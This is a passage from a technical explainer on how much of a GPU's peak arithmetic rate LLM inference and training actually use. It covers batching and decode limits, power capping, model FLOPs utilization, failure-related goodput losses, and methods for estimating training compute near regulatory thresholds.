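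Agents also resend nearly the same context at every turn, and a server that still holds the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. The AgentX test data has a cache hit rate above 95%, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens may need prefill for fewer than 5,000. Multiplying all prompt tokens by the FLOP per token would overstate the prefill work about twentyfold.

A server without enough room for the cache has to recompute parts of it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA and Nebius on eight B300s serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the chips kept the cache only in their own memory, 60% of the prefill work was recomputation. Adding shared storage for the cache produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. Recomputed FLOP count toward utilization, so a chip can show higher utilization while producing fewer output tokens.

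### Combining the two phases

Suppose the two H100s answer 64 requests together, each with 1,024 input and 1,024 output tokens. Prefill takes 2.3 seconds at peak speed, and decode takes 13.1 seconds at full memory bandwidth. Over those 15.4 seconds the chips do 18.6 quadrillion FLOP, which is 31% of what they could do at peak speed. During decode alone, they run at 18% of peak.

Most serving software now mixes pieces of new prompts into the decode steps, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. If prefill overlapped perfectly with decode, the whole job would take 13.1 seconds and run at 36% of peak. Real software takes longer because it has to reread the earlier part of a prompt's KV cache for each new piece.

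*How fast can an LLM go?* compares such limits with published serving benchmarks and finds that most systems reach 20% to 50% of them. In the example, that would be roughly 6% to 18% of peak.

### What real systems reach

Decode for a single user runs well below even the low limit set by memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed steps of three models with seven or eight billion weights on an A100. With 2,048 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B took 19.3 milliseconds per step, compared with a minimum of 8.0 milliseconds to read its data at full bandwidth. With 16,384 tokens, the step took 41.5 milliseconds and the minimum was 8.9. Across the A100 tests, the minimum was 19% to 42% of the measured time.

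Much of the difference comes from overhead that a server incurs at every step regardless of batch size. Chen and colleagues list launching each small program on the GPU, copying intermediate results to main memory and back, and pausing while the CPU and GPU synchronize. A large batch spreads this overhead over many tokens.

Small batches also waste some of the matrix units' capacity. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), the H100's BF16 matrix instruction always handles 64 rows, so a batch of eight sequences fills only an eighth of each instruction.

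Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured utilization with and without batching in *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation*. On one H100, they ran three models that understand and produce speech, first handling requests one at a time in PyTorch and then sending up to 512 at once to vLLM, a widely used serving program.

| Model | Weights in the language model | Tokens per second, unbatched | Share of peak, unbatched | Tokens per second, batched | Share of peak, batched |
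|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagpiper | 8 billion | 52.7 | 0.096% | 5,694.5 | 9.95% |
| OpusLM | 7 billion | 36.5 | 0.311% | 4,582.9 | 9.89% |
| OpusLM-Dialogue | 1.7 billion | 53.9 | 0.290% | 5,870.5 | 3.28% |

Bagpiper's unbatched figure can be checked from its decode speed. At 16 billion FLOP per token, 52.7 tokens per second is 0.84 TFLOP/s, or 0.09% of the BF16 peak and about a quarter of the decode limit. The unbatched figures for the two OpusLM models are several times higher than their decode speeds imply, perhaps because the figures include prompt processing.

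Batching made Bagpiper 108 times as fast, but it still used only a tenth of the peak. The 512 requests included queued ones, so the actual batch may have been smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute the smallest model's 3.28% to low arithmetic intensity. Small size alone cannot explain it, because the number of weights cancels out of the decode formula. The KV cache and the fixed overhead of each step are more likely causes, since they do not shrink in proportion to the model.

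They also tested classifier-free guidance, which runs each request twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the results to improve the audio. Utilization rose from 8.0% to 12.8%, but output fell by 20%.

### Speed for each user against total output

A server's operator can choose a large batch for high total output or a small one for fast answers. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) call the speed each user sees "interactivity" and recommend comparing systems along the whole curve of total output against interactivity instead of at their maximum output.

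The industry group MLCommons publishes such curves in MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark it released in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies gives two results for Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to NVIDIA's GB300 rack. With five requests at a time, the system generated 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per request, and nine in ten answers began within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests at a time, it generated 48,929 tokens per second in total but only 32 per request, and nine in ten answers began within 9.2 seconds.

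Between those two points, total output rose 61-fold while the speed for each user fell by a factor of five. An estimate of a chat service's capacity based on the higher output would include users who waited nine seconds for an answer to start. Operators therefore also measure goodput, the rate at which requests finish within set time limits, which can fall while total output is still rising.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives the token rate per chip for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model, running in FP4 with about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request. The rates appear to include input tokens. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which takes about 74 billion FLOP without attention. With this figure, we can convert the rates into rough shares of the dense FP4 peak.

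| Output tokens per second for each user | GB300: requests at once | GB300: tokens per second per chip | GB300: share of peak | MI355X: tokens per second per chip | MI355X: share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | about 690 | 12,350 | 6% | 7,592 | 6% |
| 167 | about 181 | 4,744 | 2% | 1,909 | 1.4% |
| 240 | about 23 | 961 | 0.5% | 538 | 0.4% |

Making each user's answer 2.5 times as fast reduced the GB300's output per chip by a factor of 13. The same chip and model can therefore run at 6% or 0.5% of peak, depending on how fast the provider chooses to answer each user, which an outside estimator may not know.

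Operators commonly improve the trade-off with disaggregated serving, which runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs so that new prompts do not interrupt answers in progress. The prefill group then runs much closer to its peak than the decode group, so an estimate needs the number of chips in each.

Speculative decoding drafts several tokens with little compute and has the full model check them together, so the GPU does more computation each time it reads the weights. DeepSeek R1 has a built-in form of this. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) found in *InferenceMAX* that it gave up to two to three times the output per GPU at the same speed for each user. Rejected drafts also use FLOP, so part of the rise in utilization produces no output.

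### Why a chip with a lower peak can serve faster

In the InferenceMAX tests, AMD's MI300X ran Llama 3.3 70B well compared with the H100, especially at 20 to 30 tokens per second per user. Chen, Patel and Nishball credit the AMD chip's memory bandwidth and capacity. The MI300X has a higher specified BF16 peak, but Bekman's script measured a best rate of 668 TFLOP/s on it and 794.5 TFLOP/s on the H100.

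The rate depends heavily on memory. The test used 1,000 input and 8,000 output tokens, so a sequence holds about 5,000 tokens on average, which take up 0.84 GB of KV cache. With the weights loaded in FP8, one H100 has about 11 GB of memory left, enough for 12 sequences. At full memory bandwidth, it would generate about 500 tokens per second.

The MI300X has 192 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second. It has room for a batch of about 146 sequences and is limited to about 4,000 tokens per second, or 28 per user. Bandwidth alone would make it 1.6 times as fast as the H100, and the larger batch accounts for the rest of the eightfold difference. An operator would normally split the model over several H100s, which narrows the gap.

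When two chips have equal memory bandwidth, a higher arithmetic peak may not raise throughput. The B300's FP4 peak is 1.5 times the B200's, and both read memory at 8 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists 255 output tokens per second per GPU for the B200 and 247 for the B300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 75 tokens per second for each user. At 100 tokens per second for each user, the B300 leads with 193 to the B200's 117. Arithmetic should matter less at this faster setting because batches are smaller, so the B300's lead there probably comes from software, as the two chips ran different serving programs.

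More bandwidth does not always make decoding faster either. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that an L40S decoded faster than an H100, which has more than twice the bandwidth. The test used a batch of 32 sequences and a model with only three billion weights, and the arithmetic ran in FP32 on the general-purpose cores. The multiplications were too small to keep the H100's larger array of processing blocks busy.

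Peak FLOP/s also understates progress between chip generations. According to Nexithon Technologies, the research group Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agent workloads, with only 2.5 times its 8-bit peak. Bandwidth is only 2.4 times higher, so it cannot explain the gain either. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), the source of the estimate, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The GB300's rack links 72 GPUs, and in Epoch's model each has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight.

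### Power limits and clock speed in decode

A chip that spends most of a decode step waiting for memory uses less power on arithmetic and loses less speed when its clock is lowered. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Does the Energy Go?* on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, each with a maximum power limit of 600 watts. Together, the cards ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in BF16 and answered one request at a time.

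| Power limit per card | Tokens per second | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 600 W | about 48 | Each card drew only about 420 W |
| 500 W | about 48 | Each card drew only about 420 W |
| 400 W | about 48 | Power fell slightly and speed did not |
| 300 W | about 15 | The clock fell and output dropped by a factor of 3.1 |

The flat part of the curve shows only that decode can lose about 5% of its power without slowing down, because the cards never reached the two highest limits and the 400-watt limit cut their power use by only about 20 watts. The limits were 100 watts apart, so the sharp drop could begin anywhere between 300 and 400 watts.

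Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to clock throttling. If the clock had fallen only in proportion to the power limit, the drop would have been 25%, so power use that doesn't vary with the clock probably made it worse. If memory, leakage and other parts took a fixed 250 watts, a 400-watt limit would leave 150 watts for the compute clock and a 300-watt limit would leave 50. With the voltage already at its minimum, the clock would fall to a third of its speed. Below some clock speed, arithmetic or moving data across the chip takes longer than memory access, and decode is no longer memory-bound.

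The result was different with several users. At four requests per second, the whole server used the least energy per token under the 300-watt limit, 1,167 millijoules compared with 1,215 at 400 watts. The cards had spare capacity at that load, producing about 1,158 tokens per second when they could produce 1,494 if requests came faster. An operator with spare capacity can save energy with a limit that would greatly slow a single long answer.

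Measured clock speeds fit this account. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports them for an H200 with a 600-watt limit. Matrix multiplications ran at about 1.83 GHz in decode, where they had to wait for memory, but at only 1.5 to 1.6 GHz in prefill, which keeps more of the chip busy. Lighter operations ran at nearly 1.98 GHz.

*Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) found that decode time did not change with clock speed above 400 MHz, while prefill time depended strongly on clock speed. That threshold is specific to the hardware tested and would be a poor guide to other chips.

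A high boost clock does help in three situations:

- **Prefill with power to spare.** A short prompt may finish before the firmware lowers the clock, which makes the first token arrive sooner.
- **Small operations between the multiplications.** When their data is already on the chip, they finish faster at a higher clock, and they make up a larger share of each step when there are few users.
- **Large decode batches.** At 1.83 GHz, an H200 needs about 206 sequences to become compute-bound in BF16. At 1.35 GHz, its arithmetic peak falls to about 730 TFLOP/s, and the balance point falls to about 152. A server with 200 short sequences would therefore run faster at the higher clock, while one with 20 would see little difference.

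## Measuring how much of the peak a whole training run uses

A single B300 training a five-billion-parameter model could reach about 60% of its BF16 peak. Runs on hundreds or thousands of chips usually do worse, because the chips also exchange data, wait for one another and stop when something breaks. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) combines all these losses into one percentage:

**MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

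*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) credits the measure to Google's 2022 report on its language model PaLM. The FLOP per token can be calculated from the model's design, without reading a hardware counter. This count covers only the arithmetic that the model requires, and everything else the chips do counts as lost time.

### The FLOP in one token

The usual formula for training is:

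**FLOP per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length**

The first term covers the weight matrices, which take two FLOP per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

The second term covers attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which compare tokens independently. A head multiplies a token's query by the key of every token in the sequence, which takes 2 × head size × sequence length operations. Combining the values takes the same number again. The forward pass therefore takes 4 × head size × sequence length operations and the backward pass takes twice as many, which gives the factor of 12.

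The smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads of size 64. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the first term is 744 million FLOP and the second is 113 million, for a total of 857 million per token. If an A100 trained this model at 100,000 tokens per second, it would do 86 TFLOP/s of useful work. Its MFU would be 27%, measured against the BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s.

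The attention term is an upper estimate. A language model's tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so an efficient program can skip nearly half of that arithmetic.

### One run, several values

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 128 H100s for *Deep Ignorance*. They measured an average of 558 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 56% of the BF16 peak and 70% of the best measured matmul rate of 794.5 TFLOP/s. They counted 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, mainly because of activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass.

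MFU normally excludes such repeated work. The run took 15,632 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens, or about 9,770 tokens per second per GPU, so its MFU can be recalculated under other rules:

| Work counted | FLOP per token | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of best matmul rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including recomputation | 57.1 billion | 558 | 56% | 70% |
| Parameters and attention | 44.4 billion | 434 | 44% | 55% |
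| Parameters only | 41.2 billion | 402 | 41% | 51% |

All three rows describe the same chips training at the same speed. For comparing runs, the second row is closest to the usual definition.

MFU usually excludes recomputed work, and a test in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* shows why. Recomputing every layer of a mixture-of-experts model on four B300s cut peak memory by 25% and throughput by 21%. Repeating the forward pass adds about a third to the FLOP, but the time per token rose by only 27%. An MFU that included the repeated work would have risen by about 5% even though training slowed down.

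Attention accounts for 22% of the FLOP in the eight-billion-parameter model that Hu trained with sequences of 8,192 tokens. Leaving it out of the count would lower the BF16 run's calculated MFU from 43.6% to 33.9%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves attention out, but there it made up only about 2% of the work in pretraining, because each sequence contained several documents and tokens attended only to their own document.

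The omission may matter more in Beam's midtraining, a later stage with longer contexts. Median MFU in that stage was 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. In Hu's model, attention would need more arithmetic than everything else combined beyond about 29,000 tokens, and 18 times as much at 512,000 if every token attended to the whole context. Some of the fall in Beam's MFU therefore probably comes from arithmetic that the count leaves out.

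The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token, so counting them all would turn its 21% MFU into an impossible 450%. The same mistake is harder to spot in a model that uses a quarter of its parameters, because it could turn 20% into a believable 80%. The count also excludes input embeddings, because the chip looks them up in a table without multiplying. Including them would raise the result for Hu's model by 5%.

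A run's share of peak depends on which number format and board variant the peak is for. Olmo-core's largest stable run did most of its arithmetic in FP8 and reached 858 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 38% of the B300's BF16 peak but 19% of its FP8 peak. Reflection AI used the B300's peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for Beam, but Beam trained on GB300s, which have a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. Using the GB300 figure lowers Beam's share of peak from 21% to 19%.

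### Time lost between chips

Chips that share a model have to exchange data many times per step, and the transfer speed depends on where the chips are. In Beam's cluster, each GPU could send about 900 GB per second to others in its rack but only 50 GB per second to other racks.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to this difference. In the Olmo-core recomputation test, each GPU processed 16,384 tokens at once and sent each one to four experts spread over four GPUs. A token's vector takes 8 KB in BF16, so each GPU had to send about 400 MB to the others before the experts could start. That takes 0.45 milliseconds at the speed of the links inside Beam's racks and 8 milliseconds between racks, and returning the results takes as long again. One layer's forward pass took 10.3 milliseconds in the test, so the slower links would have more than doubled it. Reflection AI kept this traffic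 inside the racks during pretraining.

Software can hide some of the communication delay by sending data while the matrix units work on something else, but the two tasks compete for the chip's resources. When the Olmo-core developers ran communication alongside expert multiplications, the multiplications slowed by 23% to 27%. Overlapping the two could still take less time than running them in turn, but it also requires splitting the multiplications into smaller, less efficient pieces, and the developers did not adopt the method.

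Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a related problem on A100s using *CCL-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark that keeps a detailed timeline of every run. For a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, steps sometimes took longer when overlap was higher, because the ways of dividing the model that increased overlap also increased the amount of data to send. A high overlap percentage is therefore a poor substitute for measuring step time.

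Normalization is a small operation, but Beam's original program for it occupied so many of the GPU's processing blocks that the programs for sending data had to wait. Replacing the normalization program shortened each training step by 10%.

**Uneven loads.** A training step takes as long as its slowest chip. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can overload some chips even if all are equally fast. Olmo-core's headline runs avoid this by sending tokens to experts at random. On 128 B300s, a 41-billion-parameter model reached 841 TFLOP/s per GPU with random routing and 768 TFLOP/s, or 9% less, with a router that learned during training.

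**Pipeline gaps.** Developers often split very large models into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, that run on different chips. Later stages are idle at the start of a step until the first results reach them, and earlier stages run out of work before the end. If every stage takes equally long, P stages that process m small batches are busy for a fraction m ÷ (m + P − 1) of the time. The settings of Olmo-core's 1.2-trillion-parameter run imply eight stages and 128 small batches per step, so a simple schedule would lose about 5% of the time. With only eight small batches, it would lose 47%.

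**Work that grows with total parameters.** Adding experts to a model increases the weights that the chips must store, synchronize and update, but hardly changes the FLOP per token. Olmo-core's older software collected the weights from several GPUs for every small batch, including weights that few tokens would use, and its throughput fell as the developers added experts. The new version leaves the weights in place and sends tokens to them, and kept most of its speed as the model grew.

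**Waiting for the rest of the system.** Beam's data loader reads ahead to keep 500 items ready so that the GPUs do not wait for storage. Reflection AI also turned off Python's automatic memory clean-up, which had interrupted different GPUs at different moments, and instead ran it on all of them together every 50 steps. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, the training chips can also wait for other chips to finish those attempts.

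### Failures and restarts

A steady-state MFU covers only the periods when training runs at full speed. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, and the job recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, shutting down and rescheduling the job, and 4.2 minutes spent starting the training program.

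After a restart, training took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of the steady MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow periods lowered the MFU from 21% in steady running to 18% averaged over all the steps that ran. The loss averages about half an hour of steady work for each of the 103 recoveries.

Neither figure includes time when no training step was running, or steps that the job had to repeat. Reflection AI measures those losses with goodput, the share of the run's duration spent on steps that contributed to the final model. (The word has a different meaning in inference.) Beam's goodput was 77%, so about five days produced no lasting progress. At the median recovery time, the 103 recoveries would account for only 17 hours of that, and another 1.7 days went to other uses of the cluster. Most of the remainder was probably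 work lost because it came after the last saved copy of the model, and recoveries that took much longer than the median.

Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%, two-thirds of the steady figure of 21%. Applying 21% to the whole 21.9 days would overstate the compute by about 50%.

Most of the lost time was avoidable. Reflection AI restarted the job before the last fifth of the steps with better failure detection, new alert thresholds and a different schedule for saving the model, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%.

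### Reported values

| Run | Chips | MFU, as share of BF16 peak | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | Active parameters, no attention |
| Beam, average over steps | 6,144 GB300 | 18% | The same, with slow periods after restarts |
| Olmo-core, 12.9 billion parameters | 16 B300 | 40% | Active parameters and attention, best rate seen |
| Olmo-core, 296 billion | 512 B300 | 34% | The same |
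| Olmo-core, 1.2 trillion | 512 B300 | 38% | The same, mostly FP8 arithmetic |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | 128 H100 | 56% | All work, including recomputation |
| Hu, 8 billion, BF16 | 32 GB200 | 44% | Parameters and attention |
| Hu, 8 billion, NVIDIA's FP4 software | 32 GB200 | 64% | The same, FP4 arithmetic |

Beam and the largest Olmo-core runs are the closest comparison, since both involve mixture-of-experts models on Blackwell Ultra chips and both use 2,250 TFLOP/s as the peak. Beam's steady MFU is little more than half of Olmo-core's 38%. Beam's figure comes from training a real model with a learned router on twelve times as many GPUs, mostly in BF16. The Olmo-core figures come from short test runs with random routing, and the developers chose the best rate they saw for each configuration. One configuration reached 855 TFLOP/s per GPU in its best run but only 781 and 740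 in two repeats with the same settings. The developers suspected problems in the cluster but never found the cause.

A figure near Beam's is therefore a safer guess than one near Olmo-core's for a large mixture-of-experts run whose efficiency is unknown. Dense models are more efficient, but the two in the table are small and ran on at most 128 GPUs.

### Newer chips and lower percentages

A new chip can train a model faster and still have a lower MFU. Suppose a training step on an older chip takes 100 milliseconds, 60 for arithmetic and 40 for communication and other delays, and the MFU is 45%. A new chip with 2.5 times the peak does the arithmetic in 24 milliseconds. If the other 40 milliseconds stay the same, the step takes 64 milliseconds. The new chip processes 56% more tokens per second, but its MFU is only 28%, because the peak grew more than the speed.

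O'Brien and colleagues report an MFU of 56% on the H100 and the Olmo-core developers report 38% on the B300, which seems to fit this pattern. Most of the difference comes from the counting rules, because the H100 figure includes recomputation. Without it, the H100 figure is 44%, or 434 TFLOP/s, so the B300 did about twice as much useful arithmetic per second with an MFU six points lower. The models, scales and number formats also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chip.

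Lower-precision formats have the same effect within one generation. Hu's training ran 1.47 times as fast with NVIDIA's FP4 software as it did in BF16, but MFU, measured against each format's own peak, fell from 44% to 16%.

A training run with a lower MFU can also use fewer GPU-hours to reach the same quality. The Olmo-core developers give a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts model matches a dense model's quality with half the FLOP. With good software, it trains in 60% of the dense model's time, so it uses 40% fewer GPU-hours even though its MFU is 17% lower. With poor software, it takes 93% of the time, and most of that saving disappears.

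MFU comparisons are most useful when the model and hardware stay the same, because a higher value then means faster training. Ding and colleagues found that higher MFU generally went with shorter training steps, and that one training program, with the best settings they could find for it, could be up to three times slower than another on identical hardware.

In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much performance better software could recover. They had AI agents write a new training program for each of seven combinations of model and chip, using NVIDIA's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910. At the same training quality, MFU was between 4.7% and 33.2% higher in relative terms than with established programs, so a run at 40% would reach between 42% and 53%. Better software can therefore often raise a low MFU, but the gain depends on how well the existing software is already tuned.

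### MFU as a predictor of power

Engineers who simulate a cluster before building it can calculate MFU but have no power meter to read. Enskat and Wiesner tested whether one could stand in for the other. They measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU, one GPU at a time, with three model families, three number formats, seven batch sizes and two context lengths. For each GPU, they fitted a straight line:

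**power = fixed power + slope × MFU**

With one line per GPU, the average error was between 3.5% and 13.7%. The slope was 4.49 watts per percentage point of MFU on the A100 and 1.21 on AMD's MI210, so each type of GPU needs its own measurements. The smallest error, on the L4, means little because that card's power ranges only from 64 watts when idle to its limit of 72.

Fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size cut the error to about 1%. However, each line rests on only six configurations, and the context length made no measurable difference. The researchers also calculated the error on the data they had used for fitting, so the error could be larger for a new model.

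The single line fails when memory limits the speed, as it does with a batch of one sequence:

| GPU | MFU, batch of 1 | Power | MFU, batch of 128 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.4% | 189 W | 28.1% | 307 W |
| NVIDIA L40 | 0.4% | 200 W | 31.8% | 315 W |
| AMD MI210 | 1.2% | 72 W | 44.3% | 148 W |

On the A100, MFU rose about 70-fold between the two batch sizes while power rose by only 62%. Data movement, leakage and idle parts of the chip all use power without adding to the FLOP count. A line fitted to all batch sizes underestimated the power of the data-centre cards by 70 to 120 watts at the smallest size. Enskat and Wiesner expect the same problem in decode, which is also memory-bound, but they did not test inference.

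They also did not test training on several GPUs, where chips spend part of each step sending data or waiting. A simulator that applies their method to a cluster needs a separate estimate of the power drawn during that time. The relation is even less reliable for estimating useful arithmetic from power, because an A100 drawing 189 watts could be doing almost none.

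## Estimating effective compute from chips and time

Outsiders rarely know how many tokens per second a training run processed. They more often know, or can guess, how many chips it used and for how long. With those two numbers, the estimate is:

**effective compute = chips × seconds × dense peak FLOP/s × MFU × share of time running**

The last factor is goodput, in the training sense.

### Where the inputs come from

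**Chips.** Developers sometimes publish how many chips they use. Otherwise, an estimator can work it out from a site's electricity supply. *Estimation*, the method the research group Epoch AI uses for its database of AI models, multiplies a GPU's power limit by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in the building. This gives about 1,380 watts per H100, so a 100-megawatt site could run roughly 73,000 of them. The factor of 1.82 comes from one NVIDIA server, the DGX H100, and will be wrong for other designs.

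*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual length of a large training run at two to four months. A wrong guess within that range can double or halve the compute estimate.

**Dense peak** is the most certain input once the exact product and number format are known. Confusing a B300 with the GPU in a GB300 changes the figure by 11%.

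**MFU.** Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language model training, a factor of three.

**Share of time running.** Beam's goodput was 77% over its whole pretraining.

These uncertainties partly cancel, because one input may be too high while another is too low. If they are independent, and each is a factor f above or below the best guess, the combined factor F follows from:

**(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …**

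Suppose an estimator knows the chips within a factor of 1.2, the time within 1.25, the peak and the share of time running within 1.1 each, and the MFU within 1.55. Multiplying the five factors gives 2.8, but this assumes every error is in the same direction. The formula gives 1.7, and the MFU contributes about two-thirds of the sum of squares. If the developer published the MFU to within 10%, the combined factor would fall to 1.4.

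Whether an estimate needs a separate deduction for downtime depends on how the MFU was calculated. Beam's steady MFU of 21%, for example, still needs a deduction for failures and slow restarts. An average MFU calculated from a run's total FLOP and total GPU-hours already includes any downtime those hours cover, so deducting it again would count it twice.

### Counting from the model

The other method needs no information about hardware:

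**effective compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token counts each time the model trains on it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. That makes 10 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this count without attention gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The detailed count that Erben and colleagues cite is about 7% higher, at 4.06 × 10²⁵. Roughly 95% of the model's training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens.

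The Commission's guidelines treat attention as negligible when the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the context length, but this test is too easy to pass. Hu's eight-billion-parameter model, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, has more than ten million times as many parameters as that threshold, yet attention took 22% of its FLOP. The width of the model's token vectors is a better guide than the parameter count. In a standard design, attention increases the FLOP spent on the weights by a fraction of roughly (sequence length) ÷ (6 × vector width).

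Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from the model's design and training data when it has those details, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, because a developer can get utilization from its own logs, and a cloud provider can partly confirm the number of chips and hours without learning the model's design or the size of its training data. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two.

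### A forecast near a threshold

Suppose a developer plans to use 10,000 chips, each with a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, for 90 days. The calculation starts with the peak:

10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds = 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table multiplies this by several values for the average share of peak. The last two columns show when the same cluster would reach the two thresholds that laws on AI models use.

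| Average share of peak | Basis | FLOP in 90 days | Days to 10²⁵ | Days to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Spec sheet alone | 1.75 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 51 |
| 60% | Top of Erben and colleagues' range | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 9 | 86 |
| 50% | Top of Epoch AI's usual range | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 103 |
| 35% | Llama 3.1 405B, whole run | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 147 |
| 21% | Beam, steady training | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 24 | 245 |
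| 14% | Beam, after failures and restarts | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 37 | 367 |

The run crosses 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days only if it averages more than 57% of the chips' BF16 peak. The evidence suggests that mixture-of-experts models run well below that. A dense model trained in FP4 could exceed it, since Hu's training with NVIDIA's FP4 software reached 64% of the BF16 peak. That test used only 32 GPUs, and a run on 10,000 would probably reach a lower percentage.

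At every MFU in the table, the run passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within 37 days, so a developer in this position can be certain before training starts that the run will cross it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators at about that time, when they commit the resources for pretraining.

### Checking the method on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter version. At a peak of 989 TFLOP/s each, the chips could have done 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Dividing the training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by this gives an average of 35% of peak, or 37% if the training compute includes attention.

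The 3.8 × 10²⁵ is itself a count of operations derived from the model, so it can't independently confirm the 35%. That percentage is still a useful calibration for other large dense models on H100s. Knowing the GPU-hours also narrows the estimate. The 30.84 million hours equal 78 days of continuous use on the 16,384 chips that Erben and colleagues report. An outsider who knew only the number of chips, and assumed two to four months at 20% to 60% of peak, would get 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ lies near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but the ends differ by a factor of six.

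### Checking it on Beam

Beam is a stronger test because Reflection AI published enough to estimate its pretraining compute both ways. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The estimate from these figures is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware estimate starts from 6,144 GPUs running for 21.9 days, or 3.23 million GPU-hours. At the peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s that Reflection AI used for its MFU, that is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying by the average MFU of 18% and the goodput of 77% gives 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is 9% more than the count. The MFU may be slightly too high, because a plain average over training steps gives slow steps the same weight as fast ones even though slow steps take longer.

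An outsider who did not know the MFU would make a much worse estimate. Assuming 40% of peak, in the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, gives 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Beam's pretraining. That is more than three times the real figure and wrongly puts the run just above the EU threshold.

Reinforcement learning makes the total less certain. Reflection AI ran this stage on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. If all of them were busy throughout, they used about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice the pretraining total. The chips generated over 100 million attempts at tasks, and generating text uses a small share of a chip's peak performance.

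| Assumed share of peak in reinforcement learning | FLOP in that stage | Total with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 14% (same as pretraining) | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The total leaves out midtraining and other smaller stages. Whether it exceeds 10²⁵ depends mostly on the utilization of the chips used for generation, so the pretraining MFU is the wrong number to use for them.

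### How outside estimators choose utilization

Epoch AI records a developer's own compute figure when there is one. Without it, the group counts from the model if it can, and otherwise multiplies chip-time by peak and an assumed utilization. It takes the utilization from comparable models of the same period and describes 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. For an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 V100-days, it assumed FP16 and 30%:

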